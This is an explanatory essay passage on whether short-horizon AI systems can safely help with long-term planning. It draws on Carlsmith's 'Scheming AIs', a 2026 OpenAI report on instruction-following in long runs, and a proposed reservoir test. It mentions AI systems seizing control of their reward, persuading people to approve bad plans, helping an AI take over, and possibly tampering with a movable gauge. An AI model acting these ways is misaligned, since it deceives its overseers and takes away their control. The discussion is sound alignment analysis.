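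A system with no long-term goal could still be useful for long-term planning. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and aims only for the reward it gets when the person approves of that step. If the person can recognise good steps, the system's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars. The person then gets a long-term plan that they could not have made themselves.

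This works only if the person can judge each step when the system suggests it and the system can't seize control of its reward. The operators can probably judge a release schedule for the coming week, but they may not be able to judge a site for a second dam. Carlsmith notes that if the system can persuade people to approve bad plans, they will get plans that look good but don't work, though these still differ from plans designed to help an AI take over.

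He accepts that there are other reasons to doubt the approach. Developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to keep them short-term, and someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. Training a system directly on long-term goals might also give better results, and companies will want systems that maximise profit over a year. Even when a system does short tasks, developers want it to give some weight to the distant future. For example, it should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

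OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer. Forgetting an instruction is different from acquiring a new goal, but the finding suggests that models that follow instructions on short tasks won't necessarily follow them on long ones. A more direct test of the dispute between Christiano and Ngo would be to train systems on short tasks in which following the instructions always earns the highest score, then give them longer tasks in which it doesn't, such as spending a year in charge of a simulated reservoir with a movable gauge.
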